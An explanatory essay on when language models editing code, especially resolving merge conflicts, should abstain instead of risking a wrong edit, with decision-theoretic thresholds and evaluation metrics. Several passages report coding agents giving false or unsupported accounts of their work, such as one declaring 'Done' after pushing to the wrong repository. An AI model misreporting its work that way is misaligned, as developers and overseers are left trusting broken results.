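# Abstention versus wrong answers in code edits by language models

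## Merge conflicts and the three outcomes of an automated edit

A program that edits source code for a developer can make a correct change, make a wrong one, or abstain, leaving the code as it was. Language models now do a great deal of this work, including fixing reported bugs, suggesting the next lines as a programmer types, and combining changes that two people made to the same file. Many of the best-known scores for such work count only correct changes, so a wrong change and no change both score zero, although they leave the developer in very different positions. Merge conflicts show the difference most clearly because the software that detects them has had a standard way of abstaining for decades.

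### Version control and the three-way merge

A version control system stores the history of a project as a series of snapshots, or commits. Git is the most widely used. Developers who want to work without disturbing one another each start a branch, a separate line of commits that begins at a shared point, and merge the branches later. In an example from Git's manual, a branch named "topic" leaves the main line, "master", at commit E, and work continues on both:

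```
      A---B---C topic
     /         \
D---E---F---G---H master
```

The merge produces commit H, which has C and G as its parents and should contain the work of both lines.

To build H, Git compares the tip of each branch with their last common version, here E, to find what each side changed. This is called a three-way merge because it uses three versions. Git and many other systems use the diff3 algorithm, which began as a Unix utility that Randy Smith created in 1988, according to *Merging with diff3* (2017). *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools* (Schesch, Featherman and colleagues, 2024) divides the procedure into two phases. The tool first aligns the three texts by finding the stretches that neither branch changed. Then it applies a few rules to everything in between. If both branches contain the same text, that text goes into the result. If only one branch differs from the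 common ancestor, its version goes in. If all three differ, the tool reports a merge conflict.

Because these rules consider only the text and not its meaning, they can report a conflict between compatible changes or miss a real conflict. Suppose one developer renames the variable `n` to `n_people` while another changes the value on the same line. The changes are compatible, but Git reports a conflict. Now suppose one developer renames the function `mult` to `multiply` while another adds a call to `mult` a few lines further down. The edits touch different lines, so Git merges them without a warning, and the merged program calls a function that no longer exists. Both examples come from Schesch and colleagues, who point out that most earlier evaluations of merge tools would have counted the broken program as a success.

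### One conflict and three results

When Git finds a conflict, it writes both versions into the file between marker lines and leaves the choice to a person. Each such region is a hunk: the two competing versions, their common ancestor, and some unchanged lines around them for context. Git's *Advanced Merging*, a chapter of the online book *Pro Git*, works through a small case in the Ruby language. In a Python version of it, the original program printed "hello world". On one branch somebody changed "hello" to "hola", and on the other somebody changed "world" to "mundo". With the option that also displays the ancestor, the file looks like this after the attempted merge:

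```
def greet():
<<<<<<< ours
    print('hola world')
||||||| base
    print('hello world')
=======
    print('hello mundo')
>>>>>>> theirs
```

The correct resolution carries both changes:

```
def greet():
    print('hola mundo')
```

That line exists in neither branch, so no rule for picking a side would have found it. A plausible wrong resolution keeps one side and drops the other:

```
def greet():
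    print('hola world')
```

This version is tidy and runs, but half of the work is gone and nothing in the file records the conflict. Git has an option that produces this result by resolving every conflicting hunk in favour of the current branch. By default, Git merges automatically only where its rules give an unambiguous answer. Elsewhere it leaves the file as in the first listing, which is the third outcome, abstention.

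A correct merge leaves the developer with almost nothing to do. After an abstention, the developer has to merge by hand, but the markers show where and include both candidate texts. Python cannot run the file until somebody removes them. *Merge conflicts*, a help page from the Git hosting service GitLab, describes how to choose the lines to keep, delete the rest along with the markers, and then review and test the result. To postpone this work, the developer can cancel the merge and return to the earlier state.

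A wrong merge gives the developer no immediate task. With luck, the program fails to compile, or a test fails at the next run and somebody traces the failure back to the merge. Schesch and colleagues also describe a worse case. One branch had changed which object the code locks while it updates a cache, and the other had added a clean-up step just below. One of the tools they tested combined the two edits but left the clean-up step outside the lock. The result compiled and passed some tests, but it contained a race condition that neither branch had, an error that appears only when two threads run in an unlucky order. Git had left the same conflict for a person to resolve, which the researchers call the better outcome. They expect a wrong merge to do far more harm in general than an unresolved one, though they did not measure the harm from either.

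Coding agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files over many steps, rarely catch such mistakes themselves. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, the agents failed to notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. The tests they wrote helped little. On average, their work passed the benchmark's hidden tests 52.9% of the time when their own final tests passed, and 47.9% of the time when their own final tests failed.

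Schesch and colleagues classify whole merges, so a single remaining conflict makes the entire merge count as unhandled. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026), which tests language models on past conflicts, classifies each hunk separately. Percentages from the two studies therefore measure different things and are not directly comparable.

### Abstention outside merging

The three outcomes also apply to other kinds of edit. An agent that receives a bug report normally returns a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. If it abstains, the patch is empty. An assistant that completes code in an editor abstains by showing no suggestion. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly looser definition for bug fixes: a patch still counts as empty if it changes only comments, documentation or tests. An agent can then add a test to confirm that the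 code works and still count as having abstained.

Someone always has to resolve a merge conflict, so abstaining only passes the work on, but a bug report may be out of date, in which case leaving the code alone is the right answer and no work remains. Gloaguen and colleagues built their benchmark around this situation, giving agents real bug reports and code with the fix already applied. For contrast, they also prepared versions containing a weaker model's failed fix, where changing nothing is a mistake.

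An unchanged file can mean several things, and the developer needs to know which. In a reported abstention, the model leaves the code alone and the developer can see that it did, and ideally why. In a merge, the conflict markers left in the file automatically show that the conflict is unresolved. *Merge-Bench* relies on these markers in its prompt, which instructs the model to return the conflict unchanged if the intent is ambiguous. One of the prompts that Gloaguen and colleagues tested instructs the agent to reproduce the bug first and, if it is no longer there, to report that and make no changes.

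An agent that fails before submitting also produces no edit, but it has not chosen to abstain. nilenso's *Reference Tables* report results for two 2025 models on 730 tasks from the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 submitted nothing on 12 tasks and GPT-5 submitted nothing on 107, in every case because the agent hit an error before it could submit. Counting these runs as abstentions would make GPT-5 look much more cautious than it was. When the models did submit patches, they failed to solve the problem at similar rates, 399 of 718 (56%) for Sonnet 4.5 and 358 of 623 (57%) for GPT-5.

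The most harmful case is a mistaken abstention, in which the model wrongly answers that nothing needs fixing. The code is no worse, but the developer may close the report and stop looking. In practice, this is more like a wrong edit than a conflict with its markers in place.

Agents make false statements about finished work often enough for the distinction to matter. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 agents' reports on their own work with the record of what the agents did, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In a merge case from the same study, outside that sample, an agent combined the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to the server and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, and the user noticed because the pull request (the proposal to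 merge the branch) still showed conflicts.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents to order. The record did not support nine of the agents' reports, all of which claimed completion. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of them. The sample is small, but it seems that a developer can usually believe an agent that says it did not finish.

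### How to tell a correct edit from a wrong one

Software can easily detect an abstention, because the conflict markers are still there or the patch is empty. Telling correct edits from wrong ones is much harder, and which edits count as correct depends on the method.

The simplest method compares the tool's output, character by character, with what the project's developers eventually committed. It takes little computation and works for any programming language, but it rejects good edits that differ only in layout. Schesch and Ernst therefore also compare the two texts after removing comments and normalising the spacing. In the greeting example, both methods would still reject `print("hola mundo")` because of its double quotation marks, although it does exactly what the single-quoted line does. Because of such cases, Schesch and Ernst treat the match after normalisation as a lower bound on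 correctness.

The bound can fail because the developers may have committed an incorrect merge. Schesch and colleagues cite a study in which more than 9% of the merges that Git completed without a conflict failed to build or failed their tests. If such a merge enters the history unnoticed, comparing tools against the history favours one that repeats the error over one that avoids it.

Differences in wording don't matter when an edit is judged by running the project's tests, since any version that behaves properly passes. Most of the remaining errors are wrong edits that pass because no test exercises the part they broke. Schesch and colleagues measured 100 of their Java projects and found that the tests covered 53% of the code on average, and they acknowledge that their count of wrong merges is too low as a result. Some tests also pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to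 the code, so the researchers ran tests up to five times and counted a single pass as success.

People make mistakes here too, and project maintainers who review a change tend to let errors through. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 changes that maintainers had accepted and that agents claimed made software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made things slower, and 14 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. Researchers who label merges by hand rarely know the codebase, and those who also wrote the tool under test have a reason to judge its merges generously.

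When tools can abstain, the direction of a scoring method's errors affects which tool looks better. A strict method counts some correct edits as wrong, which makes a cautious tool look better than it is, while a lenient method counts some wrong edits as correct, which favors a tool that always acts.

### Reward, and why counting correct edits favours guessing

The same judgements are also used to train models through reinforcement learning. A grading procedure gives each output a number, called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. One common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model learns to produce whatever the grader rewards, including outputs that the grader scores highly by mistake. Developers must also choose the reward for abstaining.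 In experiments with question answering, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that coding agents edit too readily because most of their training tasks require a change.

Most public benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real bug reports and requests from open-source projects, ranks models by the percentage of tasks they resolve. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* shows that the evaluation software counts empty patches separately from patches that fail the tests, but the published percentage counts both as unresolved. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten influential evaluations, including SWE-bench, and found only one that gives even minimal credit for expressing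 uncertainty.

If a model has probability p of getting an edit right, an attempt earns p points on average under such a score and an abstention earns zero. Attempting the edit is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if it is only one in a hundred. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes more generally that the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading is never to abstain.

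Two hypothetical tools each face 100 merge conflicts. The first resolves all of them, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. The second resolves 55 correctly and 5 wrongly, and leaves the other 40 in place with their conflict markers. The first tool ranks higher on a count of correct edits, but a developer who chooses it gets five more correct merges and 35 more wrong ones, with nothing in the files to tell them apart. Whether the first tool is better depends on how much harm a wrong merge does compared with the good of a correct one. The same ratio determines how confident a model should be before it edits.

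## Theory: when an edit is worth making

The first hypothetical tool makes five more correct merges than the second but also 35 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong merge does less than one seventh as much harm as a correct merge does good. This ratio of harm to good is the error-cost ratio, λ. Harm and good are both measured by how much worse or better off the developer is than if the tool had abstained and left the code alone.

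### The break-even rule

Suppose a correct edit scores +1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong edit scores −λ. If the model has probability p of getting the edit right, the average score for making it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining always scores 0, so the edit is worth making when this average is above zero, which happens when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence, at which editing and abstaining are equally good.

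| λ | Break-even confidence | Average score of an edit with p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | +0.73 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.60 |
| 2 | 66.7% | +0.40 |
| 5 | 83.3% | −0.20 |
| 10 | 90.9% | −1.20 |

A benchmark that counts only correct edits sets λ to zero, so the break-even confidence is also zero. When λ is high, a small increase in this threshold can substantially reduce the tolerable share of errors. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 raises the threshold by less than eight percentage points but lowers that share from one in six to one in eleven.

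At λ = 2, the first tool scores 60 − 2 × 40 = −20 over its 100 conflicts, and the second scores 55 − 2 × 5 = +45. A developer who merges everything by hand scores 0, so using the first tool is worse than using no tool, even though it produces more correct merges than the second.

### Chow's reject option

The rule is much older than language models. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, some of which were hard to recognise because of worn print or noise in the device. The machine could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow assigned a weight to each consequence of the machine's decisions and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rejection rule and derived the general relation between the error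 and rejection rates.

Chow assumed that an error has a greater loss than a rejection, and a rejection a greater loss than a correct answer, as Hu (2011) recounts in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and c for a rejection. If an answer is correct with probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the machine should answer when p is above 1 − c. With c = 1/3 the threshold is two thirds, the same as for λ = 2.

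Chow's machine chose among a fixed set of characters, whereas an edit can be any text. The argument still applies because the only probability it uses is the probability that the best candidate is right. A more important condition is that an abstention must be better than a wrong edit and worse than a correct one. If a wrong edit were no worse than an abstention, the model should always edit, and if a correct edit were no better, it should never edit.

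### The same rule on other scales

Published scoring rules use many different numbers for the three outcomes. Let C, A and W be the values of a correct edit, an abstention and a wrong edit, with C the highest and W the lowest. Editing is better when pC + (1 − p)W is greater than A, so the break-even confidence is

(A − W) / (C − W)

and λ is (A − W) / (C − A). Adding the same amount to all three values, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes neither result. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, work with costs instead and relate Chow's threshold to the ratio (reject − correct) / (error − correct). This is the largest acceptable chance of an error, and subtracting it from 1 gives the break-even confidence.

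In the general formula, λ depends on the reward for abstaining, which is often overlooked. Suppose a training procedure gives +1 for a correct edit, −1 for a wrong one and +0.2 for abstaining. Compared with abstaining, a correct edit gains 0.8 and a wrong one loses 1.2, so λ is 1.5 and the threshold is 60%. Ignoring the reward for abstaining would give λ = 1 and a threshold of 50%.

For merges, Schesch and colleagues use a cost factor k, the cost of a wrong merge divided by the cost of resolving the conflict by hand. They set the cost of a correct merge to zero. If resolving the conflict by hand costs 1, a correct merge saves 1 and a wrong merge adds k − 1, so λ = k − 1. When a wrong merge is twice as bad as a correct one is good, λ is 2 and k is 3. Using k = 2 instead would lower the break-even confidence from 67% to 50%.

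They measure a tool's value by the reduction in developer effort, which is 1 minus the share of unhandled merges minus k times the share of wrong ones. Because the shares of correct, unhandled and wrong merges add up to 1, this equals the share of correct merges minus (k − 1) times the share of wrong ones, which is the net benefit at λ = k − 1. In their example, a tool makes 85 correct merges and 5 wrong ones and leaves 10 unhandled. At k = 3, both formulas give a 75% reduction in effort.

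Evaluations of question answering often start with the desired confidence threshold and set scores to match. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which makes t the break-even confidence. It lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Moon (2026) tests this rule in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores the same three outcomes 1 − τ, −τ and 0, where τ is the threshold. Every row below has λ = 2 and a break-even confidence of two thirds.

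| Scale | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit, λ = 2 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Chow, costs with c = 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Schesch and colleagues, costs with k = 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Kalai and colleagues, t = 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, τ = 2/3 | +1/3 | 0 | −2/3 |

Papers also use the letters inconsistently. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, penalises a wrong answer by k = 4 and derives a threshold of 80%. Its k is λ, and the same penalty would be k = 5 on the merge scale.

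Scales that lead to the same decisions can make the same gain look large or small. Moon points out that on the scale where abstaining earns t, the advantage over always abstaining equals the net benefit multiplied by 1 − t. At t = 0.9, a net benefit of 0.50 becomes an advantage of 0.05.

### The cost of checking each edit

So far a correct edit has cost the developer nothing, but somebody usually has to read it first. Let r be the cost of reviewing one proposed edit, as a fraction of what a correct edit gains. The developer pays it whether the edit is right or wrong, so the average score falls to p(1 + λ) − λ − r, and the threshold rises to

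(λ + r) / (1 + λ)

If resolving a conflict by hand takes ten minutes and checking a proposed resolution takes one, r is 0.1, and at λ = 2 the threshold rises from 67% to 70%. If checking takes five minutes, the threshold rises to 83%. Once checking takes as long as resolving the conflict by hand, no edit is worth proposing, however reliable the model is.

This formula adds r to the harm of a wrong merge. If a measured k already includes the time spent checking the wrong merge, adding r would count that time twice, and the threshold should be (k − 1)/(k − r). At k = 3 and r = 0.2, the first formula gives a threshold of 73% and the second gives 71%.

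*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) sketches a similar calculation for a bug-fixing agent at Google but leaves its use to future work. Let V be the value of closing a bug with a fix, C the loss from leaving it in the code and H the effort of a human review. Showing a patch with probability p of success is worth pV − (1 − p)C − H on average, and withholding it is worth −C, so a patch is worth showing when p is above H/(V + C). If V and C together are worth ten hours of work and the review takes one, the threshold is 10%. It is this low because the calculation counts no loss from a wrong patch beyond its review (λ is zero in the terms used above), which is reasonable only if reviewers reject every wrong patch.

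Suppose instead that reviewers catch 80% of wrong edits and never reject a correct one, and that reviewing any edit takes effort r = 0.2. If an uncaught error has λ = 10, review reduces the average harm of a wrong edit from 10 to 2, not counting the effort. The threshold is then 2.2/3, or 73%, compared with 91% without review. Review lowers the threshold by catching errors, though the effort it takes raises it.

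The value of r can also grow with the number of proposals. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that update software documentation, notes that every unnecessary patch takes maintainers' attention in triage, review and later maintenance. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, describes review as an emerging bottleneck. It cites a project where one developer produced as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in the preceding three years working alone. In such a queue, each extra proposal also delays the others, and a fixed r leaves out that delay.

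### A tool's average and its potential

The break-even rule applies to individual edits, and applying it to a tool's average success rate can lead to the wrong decision. For example, at λ = 2, a model might have a 90% chance of resolving each of 50 easy conflicts and a 30% chance of resolving each of 50 hard ones.

| Conflicts resolved | Correct | Wrong | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 | 40 | −20 |
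| The 50 easy ones | 45 | 5 | +35 |
| The 50 hard ones | 15 | 35 | −55 |

The average success rate is 60%, below the 67% threshold, so a team that looked only at this figure would reject the tool. But the same model scores +35 if it abstains on the hard half. An average above the threshold can also mislead a team, by suggesting that the model should resolve every conflict. With 80 easy conflicts and 20 hard ones, the average is 78% and resolving everything scores +34, but resolving only the easy ones scores +56.

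To achieve this gain, the tool needs a signal that separates easy conflicts from hard ones before anyone knows the outcome. With an imperfect signal, it achieves part of the gain. If a confidence score selects 40 of the 50 easy conflicts and 10 of the hard ones, the tool makes 39 correct merges and 11 wrong ones and scores +17, about half of what was possible.

A tool can also abstain too much. If there are 20 more conflicts, each of which the model resolves correctly with probability 0.75, attempting them adds on average 15 correct merges and 5 wrong ones. The score rises from 35 to 40, although the share of attempted merges that are correct falls from 90% to 86%. A team that chose the setting with the highest accuracy would miss those 5 points. Plots of error against coverage, the share of cases in which the model acts, show this tradeoff across all settings.

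### When the stated confidence is wrong

In practice p is unknown, so the tool applies the rule to an estimate, often the model's own stated confidence, and the rule is only as good as that estimate. At λ = 2, a stated confidence of 80% implies an expected gain of 0.4 points per edit, but if the model is right only 60% of the time, it loses an average of 0.2 points per edit. An underconfident model abstains when it should edit. If its stated confidence is 60% but it would be right 80% of the time, it forgoes an expected 0.4 points with each abstention.

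*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that deciding whether to abstain requires knowing only which side of the threshold the probability lies on. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%. Guan and colleagues write that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact knowledge of the probabilities, which they call impossible in practice, but this is too strict for the decision itself. An error does harm when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold, and at high λ the threshold is close to 100%. At λ = 10, a model with a stated confidence of 95% that is right 90% of the time loses an average of 0.1 per edit.

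Recalibration, which adjusts reported probabilities to match past results, can stop the losses without producing the gains. If the model in the previous example reported 80% on all 100 conflicts but got 60% of them right, recalibration would replace 80% with 60%. The model would then abstain on every conflict under the rule, and the score would rise from −20 to 0. To reach +35, the model must report different probabilities for easy and hard conflicts. This problem arises in practice with code. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) report in *When to Answer and When to Defer* that standard recalibration often brings code models' probabilities closer to the truth without making them any better at ranking correct outputs above wrong ones.

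A model may also fail to act on its own estimate. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medical and science questions in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the models' stated confidence stayed steady as the penalty rose, as it should, but they kept answering when abstaining would have scored better.

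Moon gave open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their choices barely responded to the threshold. The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. At a threshold of 75%, a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. All of this evidence comes from question answering, and Moon's models are small, so it doesn't settle how current coding agents behave. It is still a good reason to let ordinary software compare the confidence with the threshold.

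That software still needs probabilities that are accurate for the cases it handles. When Moon calibrated confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the calibration to another, a threshold outside the model scored worse at 75% than the simple line in the prompt. Merges carry an equivalent risk when a score is tuned on one group of projects and used on another.

### Where the assumptions fail

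A single λ treats every wrong edit as equally harmful. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies by case, so each case has its own threshold. Suppose λ is 0.5 for a conflict in a documentation file and 10 for one in code that controls locking, and the model has a 70% chance of resolving either correctly. The thresholds are 33% and 91%, so the model should resolve the documentation conflict and leave the locking conflict alone. If it used the average λ of 5.25 for both, it would leave both alone and lose the expected gain of 0.55 points from resolving the documentation conflict.

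Screening also changes λ, because the errors that a check misses are rarely typical. Suppose that of 100 merges, 70 are correct, 20 fail to compile at a harm of 0.5 each, and 10 contain silent faults at a harm of 8 each. The average λ is 3, which gives a threshold of 75%. If the tool compiles every merge and restores the conflict markers wherever that fails, the only errors left are the silent faults, so λ rises to 8 and the threshold to 89%. Of the 80 remaining merges, 70 are correct, or 87.5%, which is above the old threshold but below the new one, and the 80 together score −10.

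Zero is only a baseline value for abstention. Leaving a conflict unresolved does more harm when it blocks a release than when it is on an idle branch, and an abstention with a useful explanation is worth more than bare conflict markers. If abstaining is worth a on the scale where a correct edit scores +1, the threshold becomes (λ + a)/(1 + λ). At λ = 2, a helpful explanation worth 0.2 raises the threshold from 67% to 73%, and a delay worth −0.5 lowers it to 50%. For bug reports, a is positive when the model correctly reports that no change is needed and negative when that report is mistaken.

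Errors also depend on one another. This doesn't change the average total when each hunk's score is added separately, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It matters when several hunks are scored as a unit. Suppose a file has five hunks, the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, and one wrong hunk spoils the whole file. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 59%. This is below the 67% threshold for λ = 2 applied to the whole file, so the model should leave the file alone, even though each hunk would pass on its own. If the model instead gets either all five right or all five wrong, the chance for the file stays at 90% and the edit is worth making.

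The penalty λ for a wrong edit is rarely known in advance. A team that cares about the average result can use the expected value of λ, because the score falls linearly as λ rises. If λ is equally likely to be 1 or 9, its expected value is 5 and the threshold is 83%. Averaging the two thresholds, 50% and 90%, would wrongly give 70%. An edit with a 75% chance of being correct would pass that threshold but lose half a point on average.

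The expected value must come from outside the formula. Schesch and colleagues leave k for future research to measure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls a penalty based on real harm impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It proposes stating thresholds openly, even if they are somewhat arbitrary. Stating them makes a test fair to the models, but a developer choosing a merge tool needs the λ of their own project.

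Chow also considered fixing the share of cases to reject and minimising the errors among the rest, which does not require weighing errors against rejections. A team might decide it can merge 40 of every 100 conflicts by hand. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard conflicts, the tool would then resolve all the easy ones and 10 hard ones, and at λ = 2 it would score +24. Leaving ten more conflicts to the team would raise the score to +35, but the team would need an estimate of λ to know that the extra manual work was worth it.

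## Theory: how metrics count right, wrong and withheld answers

A confidence threshold determines when a tool edits. A metric then turns the tool's correct, wrong and withheld edits into a score, and common metrics can rank the same tools in opposite orders. Suppose three merge tools each receive the same 100 conflicts.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 45 | 10 |
| Wrong | 35 | 15 | 1 |
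| Left unresolved | 5 | 40 | 89 |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all) | 60% | 45% | 10% |
| Precision (correct ÷ attempted) | 63% | 75% | 91% |
| Coverage (attempted ÷ all) | 95% | 60% | 11% |
| c@1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Net benefit, λ = 1 | +25 | +30 | +9 |
| Net benefit, λ = 2 | −10 | +15 | +8 |
| Net benefit, λ = 5 | −115 | −30 | +5 |

Net benefit here is in points per 100 conflicts, and c@1 is a measure from question answering that gives partial credit for blanks.

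A ranks first on accuracy and C on precision, while A and B tie on c@1. The ranking by net benefit depends on λ. Going from B to A adds 15 correct merges and 20 wrong ones, which raises net benefit only if λ is below 0.75. Going from C to B adds 35 correct merges and 14 wrong ones, which raises it only if λ is below 2.5. C's net benefit stays positive until λ reaches 10, and beyond that merging everything by hand is better. At λ = 5, a team that picked A for its accuracy would be far worse off than with no tool.

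The ranking of real models also changes with λ. Mohamadi and colleagues scored several versions of one small model on logic puzzles. The version trained without a penalty for errors scored 0.84 at λ = 0 but −2.36 at λ = 20. A version trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 at λ = 20.

A, B and C could be a single model with three settings of its confidence threshold. C would answer only the 11 merges the model is surest of, B would add the next 49, and A the next 35. The differences in the table would then come from the threshold rather than from ability, and a developer could turn one tool into another by changing that threshold.

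### Scores for a single setting

Accuracy is net benefit with λ = 0. Precision has no λ, because it ignores the conflicts that the tool left alone. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) uses the complement of precision, selective risk, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Precision is useful to someone who already has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it. A developer looking at one of C's merges can expect it to be right about nine times in ten, but precision doesn't reflect the 89 conflicts the team still has to resolve.

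Peñas and Rodrigo proposed c@1 in 2011 for question-answering tests in which a system may leave blanks. Each blank earns a credit equal to the system's overall accuracy:

c@1 = (correct + withheld × correct/total) / total

For B this is (45 + 40 × 0.45)/100, or 0.63, and for A it is (60 + 5 × 0.60)/100, also 0.63. Because the credit grows with accuracy, a more accurate tool needs a higher chance of success before one more attempt improves its score. The chance needed is about 58% for A, 32% for B and 5% for C, or λ of roughly 1.4, 0.5 and 0.06. Under c@1, the tool with the most correct merges therefore has to be the most cautious and the weakest needs almost no caution, although a wrong merge does the same harm whichever tool makes it.

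Whitehead and colleagues (2022) instead set a fixed penalty, c, for wrong answers to questions about images. Their measure, effective reliability, gives a correct answer its normal credit, an abstention zero and a wrong answer −c, then averages over all questions. When every answer is either right or wrong, this is net benefit with c in place of λ.

### Net benefit and decision curves

The formula for net benefit is much older. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy, traces it to Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce multiplied the number of correct alarms by a profit, subtracted the number of false alarms multiplied by a loss, and divided the result by the number of cases. Dividing this by the profit gives net benefit, where λ is the loss divided by the profit.

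Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis to medicine in 2006. A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient, given an estimated probability that the patient is ill. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives that if treating a sick patient brings a profit P and treating a healthy one a loss L, the doctor should treat when the probability is above L/(L + P). This threshold is the same as the break-even confidence. Doctors and patients weigh L against P differently, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, next to the results of treating everybody and treating nobody.

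For merges, applying a proposed resolution corresponds to treatment, and the predicted event is that the resolution is correct. Suppose the model from the previous section, which has a 90% chance of correctly resolving each of 50 easy conflicts and a 30% chance with each of 50 hard ones, reports these probabilities accurately. At thresholds below 30%, it attempts all the conflicts, for a net benefit of 60 − 40λ. Between 30% and 90%, it attempts only the easy ones, for a net benefit of 45 − 5λ. Above 90%, it abstains on all of them.

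| λ | Threshold | Model's net benefit | Resolving everything | Resolving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | +50 | +50 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | +40 | +20 | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | +35 | −20 | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | +20 | −140 | 0 |
| 10 | 91% | 0 | −340 | 0 |

The counts for tools A, B and C stay fixed as λ changes, but this model decides again at each threshold whether to answer. A decision curve therefore also tests whether the model's stated probabilities are right. If the model reported 60% for the easy conflicts and 20% for the hard ones, it would still rank them perfectly, but at λ = 2 it would abstain on all 100 and score 0 instead of 35.

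*Decision curve analysis* describes a comparison of two models that predict prostate cancer. One ranked patients better, scoring 0.67 against 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from those two facts which model leads to better decisions. Net benefit takes both ranking and calibration into account, because it counts the decisions that follow from the probabilities.

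### Risk-coverage curves and their area

A team can compare confidence scores before choosing a threshold by drawing a risk-coverage curve for each one. The team sorts the merges from most to least confident, accepts them one at a time, and after each step plots the share of accepted merges that are wrong. A good confidence score ranks the errors last, so the curve stays low for most of its length. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, where lower is better.

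Traub and colleagues argue that this area gives far too much weight to confident errors. If the most confident answer is wrong, it makes up all of the first group, half of the second and a third of the next. Suppose two tools each merge ten conflicts. Tool X gets two wrong, its most confident merge and its least confident one. Tool Y gets three wrong, the merges ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by confidence.

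| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when attempting all ten | 80% | 70% |
| Chance that a correct merge ranks above a wrong one | 50% | 43% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Y is less accurate than X and ranks its merges worse, yet it has the better AURC. The last row uses the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose, which is based on generalized risk: the proportion of all conflicts, not just accepted ones, that end in an undetected error. For tools A, B and C, this is 35%, 15% and 1%. The area under the generalized risk curve, AUGRC, correctly ranks X above Y.

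The problem also arises with real data. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On one dataset, AURC had favoured a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking because its rival made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Merge benchmarks can have the same distortion if they accept only the text that the developers committed. A correct merge with different wording then counts as an error, and if the model was confident in it, that error is at the top of its ranking.

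AUGRC averages over every level of coverage, including levels that no team would use, and it has no λ. A team can use it to find which confidence score separates good merges from bad ones, but not to decide whether the tool is worth installing.

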